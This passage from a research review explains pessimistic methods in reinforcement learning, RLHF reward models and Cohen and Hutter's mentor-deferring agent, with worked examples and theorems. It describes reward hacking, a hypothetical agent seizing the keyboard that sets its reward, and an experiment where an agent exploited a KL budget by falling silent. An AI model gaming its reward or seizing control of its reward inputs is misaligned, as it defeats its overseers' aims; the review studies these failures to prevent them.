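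CPQL scored a total of 1,252.1 across 15 datasets for simulated walking and running robots, compared with 1,010.2 for CQL. Its total was also higher on eight robot-hand datasets (166.7 to 93.6) and six mazes (397.6 to 303.6). On one of the simplest mazes, however, CPQL scored 68.6 and CQL scored 84.0. In tests on the two-legged robot, CPQL's performance varied less with α than CQL's did. Kim and Oh warn that the longer targets can hurt performance on low-quality data, since they rely more on what the recorded policy did. Setting λ to zero restores the one-step target.

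Too much pessimism can also hurt performance when an agent starts learning online after offline training. In Kim and Oh's experiments, the performance of agents trained with CQL dropped at the start of online learning, and it dropped more with a larger α. Agents trained with CPQL avoided the drop or recovered quickly.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), makes the pessimism more selective. Many offline algorithms already train two Q-functions, and the method uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It scores an action by the lower of the two estimates, which equals their average minus half the gap between them. If the policy's action has estimates of 5 and 9, and a similar action has estimates of 6.5 and 7, the first has the higher average, but the second has the higher score because its lower estimate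 is 6.5 rather than 5. When calculating targets, the agent moves the policy's action a short distance in the direction that raises this score. The distance shrinks to zero during training.

They added this step to two existing methods that keep the policy close to the data. With Diffusion-QL, the stronger of the two, the total score rose from 791.2 to 811.2 on nine walking and running datasets and from 417.7 to 478.2 on six mazes, though a few individual scores fell slightly. With TD3+BC, the error in the estimated values on one running dataset fell from 132.85 to 17.45, compared with 36.24 for CQL. Disagreement between Q-functions can therefore be useful offline, at least when the method also keeps the policy near the data.

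Neither method addresses cases where the offline data lack the information the agent needs. Engineers can deploy the policy to collect more, but a pessimistic policy avoids the unfamiliar situations where new data would be most useful. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose training a policy offline to explore the edge of the familiar region. The policy doesn't change during deployment, so engineers can test its behaviour beforehand.

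Roknilamouki and colleagues start with a map of how unreliable the simulator is in each situation, on which engineers choose a moderate level of uncertainty. One reward draws the agent towards that level from either side. A second rewards it for moving along the boundary where uncertainty is at that level, much as a walker might follow a contour line around a hill. If the agent were rewarded just for being at the chosen level, it could stay at one point on the boundary and collect much the same data over and over.

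In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent circled the uncertain region and seldom went too far in. When it also had a goal to reach, it explored early in the episode and then headed for the goal. An agent rewarded only for being at the boundary stayed around one part of it.

This was a proof of concept, and the researchers supplied the uncertainty map themselves. A real agent would have to estimate it, and the safety argument holds only if the map never understates the simulator's error. In spaces with more dimensions, there are also many ways to move along a boundary, so the agent might keep repeating one loop and miss the rest of the boundary.

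### Pessimistic rewards for language models

Training a language model on human preferences can produce a similar overestimation. People choose between pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly, including unusual ones that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual defence is to penalise the language model for departing too far from a reference model, much as CQL penalises departing from the data.

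Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores pessimistically. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are versions or approximations of one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the r's are the individual scores and a smaller β means more pessimism. If four models give a response 3 and a fifth gives it −5, the result is close to the average of 1.4 when β is very large. It is 0.8 when β is 10, −3.4 when β is 1, and approaches the worst score of −5 as β nears zero. Hahami and colleagues stress that the formula is useful only if the spread of scores reflects what the models really don't know.

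Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, built the pessimism into a single reward model. They used Pythia-1b, a small language model, to summarise online posts. In a second stage after the reward model's ordinary training, the language model generated 64 summaries of a post, and training lowered the score of the one the reward model rated highest, relative to a reference summary. The reward model was still trained to predict the human preferences in the data, which kept it from lowering every score.

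A larger language model then judged the trained model's summaries against human-written ones. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, summaries trained on the pessimistic reward won 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for the ordinary reward. With the penalty, the pessimistic reward won 36.0 percent and the ordinary reward 40.2 percent. Pessimism prevented a collapse without the penalty, but its best result was barely better than the ordinary method's. The experiments covered only small models and two tasks.

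Pessimism can help without any further training of the language model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a model write many answers to each question and submit the one that a reward model scored highest. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowered an answer's score when that network predicted badly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, choosing from 512 answers gave 71.5 percent accuracy with the reward model alone and 81.1 percent with the penalty.

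On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks not used to train the second network, accuracy was 1.7 percent with the reward model alone and 11.0 percent with the penalty added. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1 percent.

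## Cohen and Hutter's agent that assumes the worst and asks a mentor

An ensemble of five neural networks can represent only a few of the ways an action might go wrong, and the agent has no protection if all five miss the real one. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) ignored limits on computing power and asked what a pessimistic agent could guarantee, even against dangers its designers had not foreseen. Their agent considers a vast set of world-models, such as every one that a computer program could express. It acts in one continuous run without resets, and a mentor can choose actions in its place.

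### How the agent decides

The agent assigns each world-model a probability of being the true one and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes more. Before acting, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β between 0 and 1. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of the selected models predicts for it, and picks the policy with the highest score. Rewards and values both run from 0 to 1.

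Suppose there are three world-models and two actions:

| World-model | Weight | Value of familiar action | Value of novel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

If β is 0.8, models A and B are enough, because their weights add up to 0.9. The worst case is 0.5 for the familiar action and 0.8 for the novel one, so the agent takes the novel action. If β is 0.95, the agent has to include C too. The worst case becomes 0.4 for the familiar action and 0 for the novel one, so the agent takes the familiar action. An agent that averaged over the models would choose the novel action, by 0.78 to 0.49. Once C is in the set, its weight makes no difference, so a very improbable model can rule out an action if β is high enough.

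An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so the mentor does the exploring. The agent also has beliefs about the mentor's policy, in the form of weighted mentor-models. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and works out three numbers:

- X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model;
- Y, the agent's own best worst-case value;
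- Z, a random positive number.

The agent defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z. It also defers if Y is zero, which means that every option might be a disaster.

In the example with β at 0.95, Y is 0.4. Suppose the agent is sure the mentor would take the novel action, and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent draws model A, X is 0.9 and it defers a quarter of the time. It defers a fifth of the time if it draws B, and never if it draws C. Overall, it defers on 21 percent of these steps. When the mentor takes the novel action and it turns out well, the agent gives C less weight and becomes more willing to take that action itself.

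### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Their results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's models. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy then eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent may still defer infinitely many times, because a probability that falls as 1/t, for example, goes to zero but has an infinite sum over time.

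The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

An agent can match the mentor's value and still be unsafe, because the comparison starts from whatever situation the agent has got itself into. If the agent has wrecked its robot, for example, it only has to do as well as the mentor would with a wrecked robot. Cohen and Hutter therefore prove a separate safety result, the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. For any event E that is simple enough to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never make E happen unless the mentor has already done so.

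The proof uses a hypothetical world-model that matches the true environment exactly until E happens, then gives zero reward forever.

1. As long as E has never happened, the doom model and the true model make the same predictions. The evidence cannot favour either, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. Call this ratio c.
2. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β. If the doom model's weight is above 1 − β, the agent must therefore include it.
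3. Any policy that would cause E with its next action then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.
4. The guarantee can fail only if the true model's weight drops so low that the doom model falls out of the set. This could happen through a run of misleading observations, but a standard theorem (Doob's martingale inequality) limits the risk. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

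Putting these steps together, the agent respects the precedent for its whole life with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the true model's initial weight and c is the doom model's initial weight divided by w.

The required pessimism is extreme. Suppose w is 0.01, each extra bit of program halves a model's weight, and E takes ten bits to describe. Then c is 1/1024, and for a failure chance of 1 percent, 1 − β must be about 10⁻⁷. If E takes 100 bits, 1 − β must be about 8 × 10⁻³⁵.

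Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, which would raise w before the agent takes over. The benefit is limited because w cannot exceed 1 and the mentor's actions don't change c unless they cause E.

### Objections to the guarantee

The doom model is a copy of the true environment with a different ending, so the proof fails if the true environment is not among the agent's models. To address this, Cohen and Hutter include every computable world-model, which makes the assumption fairly harmless but the agent impossible to run. A set small enough to compute with might leave out the true environment.

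Cohen announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020 and suggested one way to approximate the agent. An adversary would take the agent's plan and search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan look foolish. Cohen also warned that such approximations might ruin the safety results.

Cohen also wrote in the same post that it was unclear how useful the agent would be once β was high enough for people to trust it. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and it is less likely to outperform its mentor. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, replied that such an agent might end up always deferring. The theorem on deferral rules this out for every β below 1, but it sets no time limit, so the agent could still defer for too long to be useful.

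Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a very cautious agent could still do better than people. They think people often miss patterns that they could be 99 percent certain of from their own observations, and that a 99 percent pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. This is plausible, but the safety bound in the example above requires a β of about 99.99999 percent.

Less pessimism might be enough to avoid some dangers. In Cohen's example, an agent has two hypotheses about its reward, which could depend on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard looks excellent under the second hypothesis and terrible under the first. An agent that considers both would leave the keyboard alone, and neither hypothesis has to be as improbable as a doom model. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and do not prove it.

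The theorem covers actions that cause E immediately. An agent might instead start a chain of events that ends in catastrophe years later. The theorem can cover this too, because "taking an action that will probably lead to E" is also an event, and the agent causes it as soon as it acts. However, this event has to be within the computing limits of the agent's world-models, and predicting the consequences of an action may take far more computation than recognising E. A more complicated event also requires a higher β.

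The theorem also applies to good events. A doom model exists for the first cure of a disease as well as for the first explosion, so the agent will probably leave both to its mentor. Shah made the related point that it is unclear whether any method that ignores what people value can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious by having it average over possible outcomes instead of assuming the worst. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes that a large negative reward, −L, is possible. After a long period of high rewards, it has much to lose and becomes averse to novel schemes. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent thinks a scheme has a 1 percent chance of leading to a reward of −L and otherwise gives a reward of 1. The scheme's average reward is about −9, so the agent would rather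 keep a reliable 0.9.

### Why staying close to an imitation may not be enough

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as β approaches 1, their agent becomes almost certain never to take an action its mentor would never take, provided such actions are simple enough to recognise. Developers of language models use a version of this rule that is easier to compute when they penalise a model for departing from a reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this version can fail when the reference model is only a learned imitation of the people it is meant to represent.

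The usual measure of how far an agent departs from a reference policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. If the reference would follow some course of action with probability p and the agent always follows it, the divergence is ln(1/p). Suppose a trusted person would never do something, but a very accurate imitation of that person gives it a chance of 1 in 1,000. An agent that does it every time has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitation, but an infinite divergence from the person.

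Cohen and colleagues prove that such gaps are hard to avoid in new situations. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over many models of the trusted person. One of these models behaves like that person until some event E happens, then does whatever earns the agent the most reward. Evidence from before E cannot count against this hybrid, just as it cannot count against the doom model. If E and the reward are simple to describe, the hybrid's program is only slightly longer than an accurate model's, so the imitator still gives the hybrid some weight. The agent can wait for E and then act like the hybrid. It incurs the KL penalty for switching only once, however long it goes on behaving that way.

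Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the minimum over its models, so the doom model makes it cautious. An imitator averages over its models, so the hybrid slightly raises the probability of behaviour that the real person would never show. An agent seeking reward can exploit that increase.

More training data helps very little, because as the data grow, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

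They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a separate program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent could depart from Mixtral's predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a long silent exchange earned a good score. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, and further silence added little because Mixtral had begun to predict it. A KL budget of 10 nats allows behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that real teachers are silent in even that share of conversations. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent of the time.

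The experiment shows that a small KL budget can permit a large change in behaviour when the new behaviour is simple. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show that the best policies for earning reward are usually simple, which the argument also requires. They did only three runs with each budget, not counting one they discarded because the agent had learned too little. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suspected that such odd outputs would also look odd in a high-level summary, which might offer another way to catch them, but noted that this would need testing.

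### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is the more cautious imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates, called the demonstrator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models predicts. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

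Suppose one model predicts left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, while another predicts 0.5 for each. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2, which would be zero if the models agreed.

If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An action the demonstrator would never take gets probability zero, so an agent with any finite KL budget cannot take it. Sometimes no permitted action is left, and the agent must ask for help. A parameter α sets how improbable a model can be and still count as plausible. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is again its initial weight.

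Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum over all time, so questions become rarer. They also prove that an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, but this bound is weak. To halve the bound for a very rare event, the event's probability under the demonstrator must fall from, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 10⁻¹²⁶.

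A small simulation went much better than the bounds suggest. The imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the human agent it replaced. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation on only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked on about 4 percent of the steps that required one. By comparison, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is around 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

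This simulation could include the demonstrator's exact policy among the models. The researchers acknowledge that this is often unrealistic for a real person, and the full method is also impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate the set of plausible models. But where a catastrophe could happen, they would want good reason to think the ensemble includes every model that matters.

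### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues don't use Bayesian beliefs. Their agent asks its mentor for help when a situation is too far from familiar ones. Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's, and the aim is for this difference to approach zero as runs get longer.

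They make two main assumptions. The first is "local generalization", which says that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. If the situations are a distance D apart, the two actions' chances of avoiding catastrophe in the second situation differ by at most L × D, for some constant L.

The second assumption limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. With two possible actions, one measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the candidate policies include every combination of actions. This dimension must be finite, and the situations must not be too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, must be finite.

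Without a limit on complexity, an agent that rarely asks for help can't reliably avoid catastrophe in the worst case. For example, a line from 0 to 1 could be divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action that reveals nothing about the others. If L is 1, a wrong action has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. But an agent that rarely asks for help must guess in most sections. Over a million steps it makes about 500,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, although the mentor would have faced no risk.

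When both assumptions hold, their algorithm predicts the mentor's action from a weighted set of candidate policies, and lowers the weights of policies that turn out to disagree with the mentor. It occasionally asks for help at random. It also compares the current situation with earlier ones in which it asked for help as a precaution and the mentor took the predicted action. If none of them is close enough, it asks for help. The learning keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

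Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that wrecks itself early does badly. In a run of T steps, where n numbers describe each state, both the number of questions and the lost reward grow roughly as

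T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Both therefore shrink towards zero as a share of T, and the total regret for catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows the number of questions this growth rate implies, ignoring constants.

| Numbers that describe a state | Share of steps with a question, in a million-step run | Length of run for the share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
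| 10 | 53% | 10²² steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² steps |

These are upper limits, and an agent might need fewer questions in practice. The limits rise so steeply because the agent has to ask about every region of the state space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that it would not have to ask about the whole space.

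The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues say that building such a detector is a major open problem. If the detector classifies a new situation as familiar, the agent acts without asking the mentor.
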